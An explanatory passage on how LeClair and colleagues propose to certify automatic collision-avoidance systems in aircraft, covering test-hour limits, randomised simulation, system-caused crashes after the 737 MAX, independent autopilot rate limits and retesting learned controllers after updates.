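The test aircraft flew for 61 hours, and the flights exposed critical deficiencies in the software. Even 61 hours without a failure would have supported only the claim that failures occur at most about once every 20 hours. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for 34 years to reach 300,000 hours. LeClair and colleagues therefore consider large numbers of randomised simulations necessary, although any error in the simulator would affect all of them.

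The strictest limits apply to dangers that the system itself creates. LeClair and colleagues draw this lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and compare the risk of collision with and without the system. Suppose 100 aircraft would crash without it. With it, 20 crash in situations it wasn't built for, 2 crash although it tries to pull up, and 1 crashes because it took over for no reason. The ratio of crashes with the system to crashes without it is 0.23, a large improvement, but the last crash would kill people who had been in no danger.

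They also want the autopilot's limits to stay independent of the collision system. The autopilot then moves the controls only at normal rates, whatever command it receives, so a wrong command causes a milder manoeuvre and the pilot has more time to cancel it. Engineers could do the same for a learned controller by putting a simple, untrained component between the software and the motors to cap speed and force.

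The proposals concern aircraft with human pilots, whose habits change slowly. A learned controller can behave quite differently after a single update, so its engineers would have to repeat at least the trials that depend on where the fallback starts.
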